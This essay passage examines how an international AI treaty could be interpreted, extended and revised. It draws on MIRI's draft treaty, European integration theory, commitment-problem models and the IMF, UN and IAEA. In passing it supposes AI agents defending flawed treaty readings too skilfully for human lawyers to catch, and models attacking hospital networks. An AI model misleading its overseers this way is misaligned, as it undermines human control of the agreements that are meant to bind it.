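Asking for consent was slow and left gaps. More than 140 states have brought an additional protocol into force, but Iran, one of the states that worried inspectors most, signed one in 2003 and never ratified it. Relying on the old agreements also caused disputes. Iran accepted the rule on early design information in 2003, then announced in 2007 that it was returning to the older rule. The agency maintained that no state could do that alone.

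### Does "training run" include thinking time?

The draft by Scher and colleagues is a good test for AI because it defines its terms. It defines a "training run" as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters (the internal numbers that determine how a model responds), including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and self-play. Alongside its main limit on training runs, the draft bans post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP.

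Suppose a company leaves a finished model unchanged but lets it use a thousand times more computation on each question, and the model becomes good enough at breaking into computer networks to alarm other governments. Under the agreement's definition, there has been no training run, because the model's parameters have not changed. The river case does not help those governments, even though "training" is a general word and the agreement has no end date, because the Vienna Convention gives effect to a special meaning that the parties intended, and these parties wrote theirs into the agreement.

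The rest of the draft supports that conclusion. A neighbouring definition excludes methods that don't change the parameters, such as prompting, and the article on verification contrasts "permitted inference" with "prohibited training". Scher and colleagues clearly knew about the gap, because they list better use of inference among the innovations that could endanger the agreement and warn that controlling it would require more invasive measures. A judge who interpreted "training run" to include inference would depart further from the text than Costa Rica did in its proposed reading of "commerce".

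A mixed case is harder. Suppose the company uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP to have its model produce millions of attempted solutions, then 10²¹ FLOP to adjust the model's parameters towards the best ones. If only the adjustment counts, the run uses a tenth of the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring starts. If the attempts count too, the total is about five times the limit for post-training. The stricter reading seems better, because the definition covers the whole "process" that optimises the parameters, and in reinforcement learning the attempts are part of that process. The parties could confirm this reading in an agreed statement without amending the treaty.

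Autonomous agents that improve software raise both kinds of problem. If they find a cheaper way to train models, the draft's separate ban on certain research should apply, because "research" is a general word that can cover work done by programs as well as people. If they only write better tools and instructions for an existing model, they have not trained anything. The research ban might still apply, since it covers work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, but its listed examples concern training methods and chips. The drafters' commentary also mentions advances in inference, but it would carry less weight than the treaty's text.

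A worried government could fall back on the draft's general ban on superintelligence, which also covers activities that materially advance towards it. But the draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction, and it is difficult to prove that any existing system can do this. The ban on advancing towards superintelligence covers activities "as described in this Agreement", so the company's lawyers would reply that the agreement describes limits on training and research, and that neither set of limits mentions inference.

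The technical body might be tempted to reduce inference by itself, since Article VII lets it restrict how fast chips run and it could use this to slow down every data centre. But the purpose of this power is to make verification possible. If the body used it to limit inference that it could already verify, it would face the same objection as the WHO did in 1996.

The draft lets one division of the technical body "interpret and clarify" the categories of forbidden research and, separately, "modify" them through the procedure in Article III. It does not explain how to tell a far-reaching clarification from a small modification. This may not matter much for the United States and China, because each can veto the body's decisions. A third country has no veto over either kind of change, and a clarification could make its companies' work illegal.

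Extending the limits to inference would amend the treaty in substance, even if not in form. The technical body might do it by rewriting the definition of "training run", but only the Executive Council can change an article's purpose. Ordinary customers use AI by running models, and a state that agreed to limit the creation of models has not obviously agreed to limit their use.

### Who controls the reading

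Critics of reinterpretation object that states can lose control of what they signed. Americans had this argument over the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing or testing space-based missile defences. The treaty described missile defences as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which hoped to build lasers and other new weapons for use in space, announced that the ban on development and testing did not cover new kinds of technology.

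The Soviet Union rejected this reading, and so did several of the Americans who had negotiated the treaty. Senator Sam Nunn studied the record and concluded that the Senate had approved the stricter reading. The administration kept to the stricter reading in practice, but in 1988 the Senate attached a condition to its approval of another arms treaty. The condition required presidents to keep to the meaning they and the Senate had shared when the Senate approved the treaty, unless the Senate agreed to a change. The Clinton administration formally returned to the stricter reading of the 1972 treaty in 1993.

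Reinterpretation can loosen a treaty as easily as tighten it, and a rival will suspect that any new reading serves whoever proposes it. An American president who wanted to permit a large training run might argue that it was really "inference", and China would have no reason to believe him.

One reply is to give the decision to someone both governments accept. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it promised to open its market for distributing sound recordings. The United States argued that this included music sold over the internet, while China said it meant only physical products such as CDs. In 2009 the organisation's Appellate Body ruled against China, holding that the terms were generic enough for their coverage to change over time. But the United States later blocked the appointment of new judges, partly because it thought they had been rewriting its obligations, and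 the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no such judges, so the rivals would interpret the treaty themselves.

Drafters can also reduce the uncertainty in advance by marking some terms as fixed and others as open to development, or by requiring consensus before a new reading takes effect. Requiring consensus, however, loses much of the speed that made reinterpretation attractive.

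Some treaties can't be updated by reinterpretation. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has compared treaties that technology has made obsolete to space junk, because they stay in force as dead satellites stay in orbit. A 1936 protocol required submarines to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. The wording was clear, but submarines had little room for survivors and were easy to sink on the surface. Navies on both sides of the Second World War attacked without warning. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol but did not punish him for it, because the British and Americans had fought in similar ways. A limit on training could also become obsolete if most dangerous capability came to depend on inference. Governments could keep reporting that they complied with it, and might see less need for a new treaty.

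### AI agents that follow treaties

AI agents could also interpret treaties. *Treaty-Following AI*, a recent legal paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy agents that obey their instructions except where doing so would breach a chosen treaty. States could then trust each other's agents without inspecting them as intrusively. The agents would have to interpret the treaty constantly, often in situations its drafters never saw.

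The paper relies mostly on drafting to deal with changing technology. Because agents can search enormous documents quickly, negotiators could write far longer treaties, with conditional rules that take effect only if a specified technology arrives. An AI treaty might limit inference only once models of a certain size passed a certain test. This would work for changes that somebody foresaw. The paper concedes that longer texts are harder to negotiate and can create new ambiguities.

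Agents could also reproduce the rivalry between their governments by relying on versions of the treaty in different languages or following their own country's legal methods. Some American courts, for example, have weighed the parts of a treaty differently from the way the Vienna Convention prescribes. A very capable agent might defend a bad reading so skilfully that human lawyers could not find the flaw. *Treaty-Following AI* treats today's agents as too unreliable for the job and favours leaving the final word to independent human experts.

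The paper proposes an evolutive reading of the existing rules on state responsibility that would make states legally responsible for what their agents do. If an agent's acts count as the state's own conduct, millions of similar decisions by agents might begin to look like later practice that establishes an agreed interpretation. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, though, the parties must be aware of a common understanding and accept it, so governments would have to know what their agents had been deciding. It would be safer for agents to apply only the readings that governments had already agreed and to stop and ask when a case was new, but they would then be no faster than the officials who had to answer.

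## Starting small and letting common authority grow

The methods described so far start from a treaty that already divides authority in some detail. Gradualists would begin with much less. Suppose the thirty states cannot agree on any limit on AI training, but agree to set up a small office that collects reports of serious AI incidents and runs a common set of safety tests. The office cannot forbid anything at first, but if it proves useful, governments may give it more to do, and authority would move to it one task at a time.

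### Mitrany's agencies

The political scientist David Mitrany made the case for this approach in a 1943 pamphlet, *A Working Peace System*. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013) explains that he opposed the world federation many of his contemporaries wanted because he thought it would repeat the faults of the state on a larger scale. He thought legal pacts like the League of Nations were no better, because their members cared more about their immediate interests than about enforcing the pact.

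Mitrany proposed starting with needs that people in many countries share and no state can meet alone, such as transport or stable currencies. Each need would get its own agency, with only the authority its task required. Governments could keep their sovereignty and their ideological disagreements, and a small agency would be easier to set up than a federation. Mitrany admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American agency created in the 1930s that ran dams and power stations across seven states without a change to the Constitution. His approach became known as functionalism, though Mitrany (1948), in *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, said he represented an anxiety rather than a theory.

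Mitrany's approach suits some parts of AI well. A government that would never accept a world AI authority might accept an office that traces attacks by AI agents across borders, since its own hospitals need the service. But Mitrany counted on experts to identify common needs rationally, which gets harder when companies and governments have a lot at stake. Engineers can probably agree on how to log an attack, but they are less likely to agree on whether a test result is alarming enough to hold back one country's best model.

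### Haas and the pressure to extend

Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, kept Mitrany's modest starting point but expected interest groups and officials to push integration forward. He studied the European Coal and Steel Community in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). He defined integration as a process in which political actors in several countries shift their loyalties, expectations and activities to a new centre that has, or demands, jurisdiction over the existing states. Niemann and Schmitter's *Neofunctionalism* (2009) sets out his theory and its later revisions.

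The process began with a single sector in May 1950, when the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority. France wanted secure access to German coal and a check on German rearmament, and West Germany wanted to escape the controls the Allies imposed after the war. Six countries signed the resulting treaty eleven months later.

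The new market then ran into problems that its own rules could not solve. Coal is heavy, and the railways charged extra for loads that crossed a border by pricing each as two separate journeys. Abolishing tariffs on coal was not enough to create a common market in it, so in 1955 the six agreed on through rates for rail. Haas thought that the sectors of a modern economy were so entangled that integrating one would keep creating pressure to integrate others, a process called functional spillover.

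Interest groups added political pressure. Once the High Authority in Luxembourg was making decisions about steel, producers and trade unions began to lobby there, and some came to want more from the new institutions. The German Social Democrats voted against the coal and steel treaty but supported the next round of treaties in 1957.

The High Authority's officials had their own reasons to want a larger role. When governments bargained without them, they tended to settle for whatever the most reluctant government would accept. The officials could arrange package deals in which each government conceded on one subject and gained on another. Later writers called this cultivated spillover.

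In 1957 the six signed the treaties that created the European Economic Community, for a general common market, and Euratom, for nuclear energy. They completed their customs union in 1968, eighteen months early. By then, however, events had already cast doubt on Haas's theory. He had predicted a European political community before the end of the EEC treaty's twelve-year transition. In 1965 the Commission, the Community's executive, tried a package deal of the kind he described, tying money for French farmers to more power for itself and the European Parliament. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, responded by keeping his ministers away from Council meetings for seven months. For nearly two decades afterwards, governments seldom outvoted one another on anything important, and in the mid-1970s Haas called his theory obsolete.

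Integration picked up again in the mid-1980s, when governments set out to complete the single market. Niemann and Schmitter regard the cooperation on migration and policing that followed as a strong case of functional spillover. Governments wanted people to cross internal borders freely, but they would not give up their own checks unless the outer border was equally secure. They also feared that a person refused asylum in one country would apply in the next. They started to cooperate outside the Community framework on visas, asylum and policing. In 1993 they brought these subjects into the EU's treaties, with decisions requiring unanimity, and by 2009 they had moved most of them to majority voting.

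Later neofunctionalists dropped the idea that spillover is automatic. In Niemann's version, functional pressure works only if decision-makers find it compelling, which is more likely when they care about the original goal and cannot reach it without the further step. Schmitter listed other ways governments might respond. Applied to the thirty states' office, they might:

- create a separate body for each new problem ("spill-around");
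- give the office stronger powers over the same subject ("build-up");
- carry on cooperating without changing anything ("muddle-about");
- take back what they had granted ("spill-back").

Spillover in AI might begin with a report to the office that a model has broken into hospital networks. The office would need records of how the developer trained that model to judge whether similar models are dangerous, and it would need data about the chips used in training to check those records. Some of those chips might belong to a cloud company in another country. Each request would follow reasonably from the last, but a government that foresees the later requests may refuse the first one.

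### Rival explanations

Andrew Moravcsik thinks that governments were in control throughout. In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), he examined five major European bargains between the 1950s and the early 1990s. In his theory, called liberal intergovernmentalism, governments first work out what they want, mostly under pressure from their own producers. They then bargain, and those that need a deal least get the best terms. Finally, they delegate or pool authority, chiefly to stop each other from breaking the deal later. He argues that the Commission's officials mattered little because governments had enough information to find the deals for themselves.

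Neofunctionalists object that intergovernmentalism treats treaty negotiations as isolated events and misses what happens between them. German steelmakers and French farmers had different interests in 1985 than in 1955, partly because thirty years of common markets had changed what they produced and where they sold it. Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly about whether to explain one bargain or a long series of them.

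Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks proposed postfunctionalism in 2009, arguing that both theories leave out the public. For decades most voters ignored European integration, so political and business leaders could shape it without them. That ended around 1992, when Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty and French voters accepted it by barely 51%. Since then nationalist parties have campaigned against the EU, and governments have had to negotiate with the next election or referendum in mind.

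Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) extended the argument to international organisations in general. People who see their national identity as exclusive tend to regard international governance as a foreign imposition, even when it brings practical benefits. By contrast, Haas wrote in a 2004 passage quoted by Tamás Dezső Ziegler that people's desire to better themselves would trump nationalism.

In 2016, Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier combined the older theories into one they called "failing forward". Governments bargain as Moravcsik describes and agree on the minimum that all can accept, so the institution they create is incomplete. The gaps eventually cause a crisis. By then governments would lose more by undoing the institution than by keeping it, so they extend it, again by as little as they can, which leads to the next crisis.

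Suppose the model in the hospital example was trained in one of the thirty states and shut down hospitals in four others. The office had doubts about the model after testing it, but had no power to act. The theories lead to different expectations about the next few years.

| Theory | What happens to the office | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Governments add the practical tasks the incident showed they need, such as tracing attacks, and keep control of who may train what | Disputes over sovereignty block even the practical tasks |
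| Neofunctionalism | Its staff, and companies that would prefer one set of tests to thirty, press for access to training records and then chip data, and governments gradually agree | Staff and companies press for more, but governments turn to separate bodies or leave the office as it is |
| Liberal intergovernmentalism | It gains a power only if the leading AI states expect to benefit, on terms that favour those with the least need for a deal | It gains a power that a leading AI state opposed and could have blocked |
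| Postfunctionalism | If parties make foreign control an election issue, governments avoid visible transfers of power or withdraw | Governments hand over visible powers despite strong nationalist opposition |
| Failing forward | Governments quickly grant the minimum that would have stopped this incident, and leave gaps that a later one exposes | Governments build a complete system at once, or cut the office back |

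Neofunctionalism and "Failing Forward" both predict that the office will grow, but neofunctionalism also predicts growth in quiet years. Postfunctionalists would point out that closed hospitals attract far more public attention than railway rates did. That attention could help the office if voters blamed the company, or hurt it if they blamed foreigners.

### The euro crisis as a test

Jones, Kelemen and Meunier built their theory on the euro crisis, which is fairly strong evidence for it. The Maastricht Treaty created a common currency and a European Central Bank but left the supervision and rescue of commercial banks to national governments. In late 2009 Greece revealed that its budget deficit was far larger than it had reported, and investors began to doubt other governments too. Banks held those governments' debt, and the governments would have to rescue the banks if they failed, so each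 made the other look weaker.

Under pressure, governments repeatedly extended their common authority, but only part of the way each time. In May 2010 they set up a temporary rescue fund that could lend up to €440 billion, and in 2012 they replaced it with a permanent one of €500 billion. In June 2012 they agreed to put banks under a common supervisor, and the European Central Bank began supervising the largest ones in November 2014. A common fund for closing failed banks followed in 2016. The Commission proposed joint insurance for bank deposits in 2015, but ten years later governments still had not adopted it.

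Moravcsik's supporters can explain much of the detail. Germany, the largest creditor, got strict conditions on the loans. Votes in the permanent fund are proportional to the capital each country contributes, and Germany's share of about 27% lets it block even emergency decisions, which need 85% of the votes. Neofunctionalists can point to the link between a shared currency and its banks, and to the central bank's promise in July 2012 to do whatever was needed to save the euro, which calmed the markets. The outcome is harder for postfunctionalists to explain, because governments went ahead despite a great deal of public anger.

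They have a better case in the refugee crisis of 2015. The common border system was also incomplete, and more than a million people arrived that year. In September EU ministers adopted a plan to share out asylum seekers, outvoting four governments. The EU aimed to relocate 160,000 people but managed only about 35,000. Hungary and Poland took none under the scheme, and several countries brought back checks at their internal borders. However, governments also gave the EU's border agency more staff and powers.

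What a country stood to lose by going back probably explains much of the difference. A country that left the euro would have risked the collapse of its banks, while one that refused asylum seekers faced few consequences. By that reasoning, the thirty states' office is weak, since a government that walked out after an incident would lose only some reports and test results. The office would be stronger if it offered something members could not easily replace, such as secure laboratories or a certificate that let a company sell its models in all thirty countries.

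### When the subject is defence

Europe's failed early attempt to integrate defence is relevant to AI because governments may treat advanced AI as a security matter. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States wanted West Germany to rearm in case the Soviet Union attacked Europe. France proposed a European army to avoid a separate German one. The six coal and steel countries signed the treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952, and four of their parliaments approved it.

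Successive French governments kept putting off the vote. Stalin died in March 1953, the fighting in Korea stopped that July, and a European army came to seem less urgent. In August 1954 the French National Assembly rejected the treaty by 319 votes to 264. West Germany joined NATO the next year with an army of its own, and the six went back to economic integration.

Integration in coal and steel did not lead to integration in defence. The two were only weakly linked, because a common steel market works well with six separate armies, and French Gaullists and Communists could both campaign against the loss of a national army. The Korean War prompted the European Defence Community treaty, but the French National Assembly did not vote on it until four years after the war began, and then rejected it. An AI office that needed thirty parliaments to ratify its new powers after an incident could easily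 face similar delays and be refused those powers.

### MIRI's six stages

In Appendix C of the paper that presents MIRI's strict draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe six stages that could gradually lead to it. They call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and elections, and both countries start to track AI chips. In the second stage, the two countries open secure channels between senior officials and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems. The reports cover each system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations, but leave out the models' parameters and algorithms. The two countries also notify each other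 before large training runs, and other countries begin to disclose similar facts voluntarily.

In the third stage, the two governments move from disclosure to negotiating a ban on large training runs and the other limits in the draft, while testing ways to verify how chips are used. The full treaty takes effect in the fourth stage. The fifth is for research into how to build superintelligence safely, and in the sixth the world puts the results into practice.

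By late 2026, the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which resembles part of the second stage, but not on a declaration like the one described in the first stage. The stages could overlap, so work on verification need not wait for a declaration.

Each stage could plausibly create pressure to move to the next. If China receives a report that lists twelve American data centres and its intelligence services suspect a thirteenth, it will want inspections. Niemann calls pressure towards deeper cooperation in the same field functional pressure "from within". But suspicion could just as well end the exchange. The appendix has no common office in the early stages whose staff might propose a way out, and it sets no dates or events that would oblige the two governments to move on. It also puts most of the difficulty into one step. Until the fourth stage, governments mainly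 share information and practise verification. They then have to accept a ban, inspectors and the consolidation of their chips at once, which is the bargain that Moravcsik would expect them to fight over.

### A framework with later protocols

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas of the Institute for Law & AI propose building the later steps into the first treaty, a framework convention. Such a convention sets common goals and general duties, and creates a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat. The parties then add detailed rules in protocols, separate treaties that each state can decide whether to join.

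Starting with a vague agreement is meant to bring in states that could not agree on details. Villalobos and Maas worry that the United States and its allies might otherwise conclude one AI treaty on model safety, while China and many developing countries conclude another that stresses shared benefits. A single framework could cover both concerns and postpone the specifics until governments know more about the technology. It would also let smaller states take part in the later talks.

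They concede that the approach has often disappointed. Needing a framework is a sign that governments are deadlocked, so the protocols may be just as hard to negotiate as a detailed treaty. Some governments also treat the framework's vague duties as the most they have to do. The climate convention took effect in 1994 and the biodiversity convention in 1993, but the four best-known agreements under them took effect ten to twenty-two years later.

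Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. It would impose detailed duties at once where states already agree, perhaps including a ban on systems that are very likely to escape control, with some verification from the start. It would also list the protocols the parties must negotiate, possibly with deadlines, and reward compliance with market access. They cite the Basel Convention of 1989, which has detailed rules on shipping hazardous waste but left liability for damage to a later protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but it has yet to take effect, which shows the weakness of the method.

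### Why the ozone protocol came quickly

The ozone treaties are the best precedent for starting with a framework. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required governments to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to damage the ozone layer, but it contained no binding cuts. Negotiators had tried and failed to agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, but they adopted a resolution to keep working on a protocol and to finish it by 1987 if possible.

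Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The protocol took effect in January 1989, less than four months after the convention did. The parties later tightened the limits until they had banned almost all CFC production.

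Governments had prepared for a stronger second treaty, although the sequence of a weak first treaty, alarm and then a stronger one looks like "failing forward". They had a draft, a deadline and a group of officials who knew the subject. Commercial conditions were also favorable, since a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The protocol made joining more attractive by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

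AI resembles the ozone case in that only a few companies build frontier models and even fewer make the chips. But OpenAI or Alibaba has no profitable substitute to sell if governments forbid its next model. A protocol that required testing and incident reports might follow the ozone pattern, since companies could comply and keep selling their models. One that stopped large training runs would be closer to the climate agreements, where some countries expected to lose a major source of income.

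### Half a century, and among friends

The main objection to gradual integration is that AI will advance too quickly for it. Europeans took about fifty years to get from common rules on coal and steel to common rules on asylum. Scher and colleagues cite forecasts, made before the end of 2025, that AI research will be automated between 2028 and 2033. Critics add that Europe's integration began among friendly democracies under American protection. Haas asked in 1961, in *International Integration*, whether other regions could imitate it. Niemann and Schmitter accept that his theory assumes developed economies and democratic politics. Chinese companies and unions cannot lobby against their government's wishes as German steelmakers could, so one of the main sources of spillover would be missing.

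The European Coal and Steel Community was only partly an agreement among friends. France and Germany had gone to war three times between 1870 and 1940, and Schuman made his proposal five years after the last war ended. But West Germany was still under occupation and needed French goodwill to recover its sovereignty. Neither the United States nor China depends on the other in that way.

Cold War rivals offer a closer comparison. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, NATO and Soviet-bloc countries agreed to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops in advance. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse. In 1990, the two alliances signed a treaty that limited their tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe. Small exchanges of information grew into inspections and binding limits between enemies, much as MIRI's stages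 assume. But this took fifteen years, and most of the progress came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. The countries also kept all the authority themselves, and Russia left the treaty in 2023.

Common authority has often grown in short bursts. Governments adopted the ozone protocol less than three years after the ozone convention, and European governments put their largest banks under a common supervisor about two and a half years after deciding to. In both cases, they built on an earlier, weaker arrangement. The staff of a small AI office could lay similar groundwork by settling on definitions, testing inspection methods, and keeping a draft protocol ready for when a serious incident makes governments willing to sign it.

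This claim is more modest than Haas's, and I think it is more believable, but it depends on governments being able to recover from the first serious incident. Villalobos and Maas warn that harm from AI may be harder to repair than climate damage. The claim also depends on the incident bringing rivals together, when each might blame the other. Drafters can do more about delay than about either of these problems. Governments could ratify a set of emergency powers along with the founding treaty and leave them dormant until a stated majority votes to activate them. The thirty parliaments would then have voted before the incident, so the office would not have to wait for them while alarm faded, as alarm did between the invasion of South Korea and the vote in Paris.

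## The view that power decides and procedure follows

Even if thirty parliaments ratify emergency powers in advance, those powers work only if the leading AI state complies when they are used, and sceptics doubt that it would. In their view, a revision clause works as long as the strongest parties accept its results, and its wording matters very little once they stop.

The League of Nations is a good example for people who hold this view. Article 19 of its Covenant let the Assembly advise members to reconsider treaties that had become "inapplicable". In 1920 Bolivia invoked it against the treaty under which it had given up its coast to Chile, and a committee of jurists replied that the Assembly itself could not modify a treaty. No state ever got a treaty revised under the article. Germany escaped much of the Treaty of Versailles in the 1930s by rearming and sending troops into the Rhineland.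 The British historian E. H. Carr concluded in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) that peaceful change would always be partly an adjustment to a new balance of force.

AI might shift that balance unusually fast. Most disputes about votes in international bodies arose from economic shifts that took decades. Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project mentions a possible future in which the economy doubles every year. If two rivals began with equal economies, and one grew at that rate while the other grew 3% a year, the first economy would be about seven times as large as the second after three years. Review conferences held every five years would be too infrequent to respond in time.

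### Why a rising state's promise is worth little

When power is about to shift, the rising party cannot credibly promise to honour today's division once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon described it in 1995 as one reason rational governments fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, explains several apparently different causes of war.

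Suppose two states share authority over advanced AI, and that authority is worth 1 in each of two periods. They can divide it however they like. Either can also attempt a breakout, abandoning the arrangement to try to take all the authority, perhaps by racing for a decisive technical lead or sabotaging the other's data centres. The winner keeps everything from then on, but the struggle destroys 10% of the value in each remaining period.

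State A is ahead and would win a breakout now with probability 0.7. Winning yields 0.9 in each of two periods, so A expects 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.9) = 1.26 from breaking out. To keep the peace, State B can concede at most the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, B will offer A only what A could then expect from a breakout. If A's chance of winning will fall to 0.2 by then, that offer is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.18 to A, so A breaks out now. If A's chance will fall only to 0.4, peace is worth up to 1.36, and A has no reason to break out. A breaks out now if its second-period chance will be below about 0.29.

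The breakout is wasteful because it leaves a total of only 1.8, while peace preserves 2. To avoid it, B would promise A 0.3 in the second period. A would then get up to 1.3 in all, and B would keep 0.7, more than the 0.54 it expects from a breakout now. But in the second period B could expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from a breakout of its own, more than the 0.7 it would keep by honoring the promise. A can foresee this, so it doesn't believe the promise.

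The sceptics' conclusion is slightly too strong even here, because the calculation assumes that B dictates terms in the second period. Suppose the treaty instead gave A 0.28 in that period and a veto over any change. B would hold 0.72, as much as it could expect from a breakout, so it would gain nothing by starting one. Peace would be worth 1.28 to A, just enough to stop it from breaking out. The veto is worth at most 0.1 to A, the amount that a second-period breakout would destroy. If A's chance fell to 0.1, no voting rule would preserve the treaty.

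A promised share of authority is therefore worth roughly what its holder could enforce when it is due. Under the schedule discussed earlier, the leading country's votes fall from 60% to 40% after five years. If its lead has grown by then, it has little reason to accept the cut, and the other countries should expect this when they sign. If power moves in small steps, small, frequent revisions are safer than one large revision because no single step is large enough to be worth a breakout.

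Authority over AI is also difficult to bargain over because it is a source of power. In a 1996 paper, Fearon studied bargaining over sources of power such as strategic territory. A state that lets its rival train larger models makes a concession now and faces a stronger rival at the next negotiation.

The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it proposed the Baruch Plan to the UN. An international authority would take over dangerous nuclear work, and the Americans would give up their bombs once the controls were operating. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each government was asked to rely on what the other would do later, and the plan failed.

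Breakouts are rarer than the model might suggest, though. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites and decided against it. They could not be sure how much a Chinese bomb would change, and a war might have destroyed far more than a tenth of what was at stake. A government might expect an AI breakout to be less damaging, because it could start one by secretly training an AI model. States without a leading AI company might also conclude that they had a last chance to act. Forethought lists cyber attacks and strikes on data centres among the threats that other countries could make if the United States pursued AGI alone.

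### Votes at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, is the best example of voting shares following economic power. A member's votes depend mainly on its quota, or core financial contribution. According to the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, major decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States holds 16.49%. The other members together hold 83.51%, so they cannot pass a major decision without the United States.

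In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double the quotas and move about six percentage points of quota share to fast-growing economies. The United States had supported the reform, but Congress approved it more than five years after the governors had, as Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform* reported. The new quotas took effect in January 2016. China's share rose from about 4% to 6.4%, which made it the third-largest member. The American share hardly changed, and the United States kept its veto.

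While it waited, China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in the same month with Britain and Germany among its members despite American objections. This alternative probably accounted for some of the pressure on Congress, and that would support the sceptics. But the reform did move votes to a rising rival through the IMF's own procedure, and the five-year delay did no damage. The shift in power was slow, and nobody could use a larger vote at the IMF to overwhelm the other members.

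Voting shares have not been realigned since. In December 2023 the governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, which leaves the distribution of votes unchanged, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. Even this increase needs consent from members with 85% of the quotas (IMF, 2025), so Congress can block it too. In October 2026 the US Treasury was still seeking congressional approval, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026). The Treasury also wanted any later realignment to use a new formula.

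The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) moved the deadline for consent to 15 November. El Comercio's *Cámara de Diputados autoriza aumento de la cuota del Perú* reported that Peru's lower house passed a bill in early December authorising the country's consent, so the deadline has presumably moved again.

IMF members have at least agreed on how to discuss the next change. The Bretton Woods Project (2026), a group that monitors the IMF and World Bank, reported that the IMF's main ministerial committee had endorsed the Diriyah Guiding Principles, meant to guide future reform of quotas and governance. The governor of the Saudi central bank, Al-Sayari, in *Statement*, called them a historic milestone after nearly two decades of impasse, but they are a modest result for that much time because the reforms themselves still have to be negotiated.

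Meanwhile, China's votes have fallen behind its economic weight. The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply* puts the country's share of the World Bank, the IMF's sister institution, at about 6%, less than half what the economic formula suggests. American and other Western officials have resisted a realignment, arguing that there is no consensus on one and that China lacks transparency.

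Formal votes also understate American influence. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* reports that the IMF scaled back its work on climate and gender under pressure from Washington and appointed the treasury secretary's former chief of staff to its second-highest post. A revision clause that redistributed votes would not affect this kind of influence.

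### Seats on the Security Council

Amending the UN Charter requires approval by two-thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of all UN members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, so any of the five can veto an amendment. Despite these requirements, the Council grew from eleven seats to fifteen in the 1960s.

By 1963 decolonisation had raised the UN's membership from 51 to 113. That December the General Assembly voted to amend the Charter to add four elected seats to the Security Council. Of the permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained. Yet all five had ratified the amendment by the end of August 1965. Both Cold War camps wanted the support of the new African and Asian states, and no government wanted to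 be the one that kept them off the Council.

The permanent members gave up only a little power, because they kept their vetoes. Before the change, five of the six elected members had to withhold their votes to block a resolution that all the permanent members supported. Afterwards, seven of the ten had to.

No later attempt to enlarge the Council has succeeded. In 1997 Razali Ismail, the Malaysian president of the Assembly, proposed five new permanent members without vetoes and four more elected ones. In 2005 Japan, Germany, India and Brazil asked for a Council of 25, with permanent seats for themselves. Italy, Pakistan and other regional rivals organised against them, China opposed Japan, and African governments insisted that new permanent members should have the veto. The Assembly never voted on either plan, and the Council still has fifteen seats for 193 UN members.

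The UN Security Council's amendment procedure has preserved a division of authority from 1945. If power alone decided, India and Japan would have permanent seats by now, and Britain and France might have lost theirs. A sceptic can reply that strong states simply bypass the procedure, as NATO did in 1999 when it bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's authorisation, which Russia would have vetoed. Similarly, if an AI treaty's voting shares no longer matched its members' power, the treaty could survive while the leading states settled important matters among themselves. The Tribune already sees a risk that the American-Chinese dialogue, which began with strategic stability, will eventually set rules for everyone else.

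### The atomic agency's board

The IAEA's board has grown from 23 seats to 35. The outgoing board designates some members, chiefly the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and a conference of all member states elects the rest. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, describes how African, Middle Eastern and South Asian states began a long campaign for more elected seats in 1977 and had won none seven years later. Then China joined the agency, and in 1984 the board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend a designated seat for it. China joined the board that year, six years before the amendment creating the seat entered into force.

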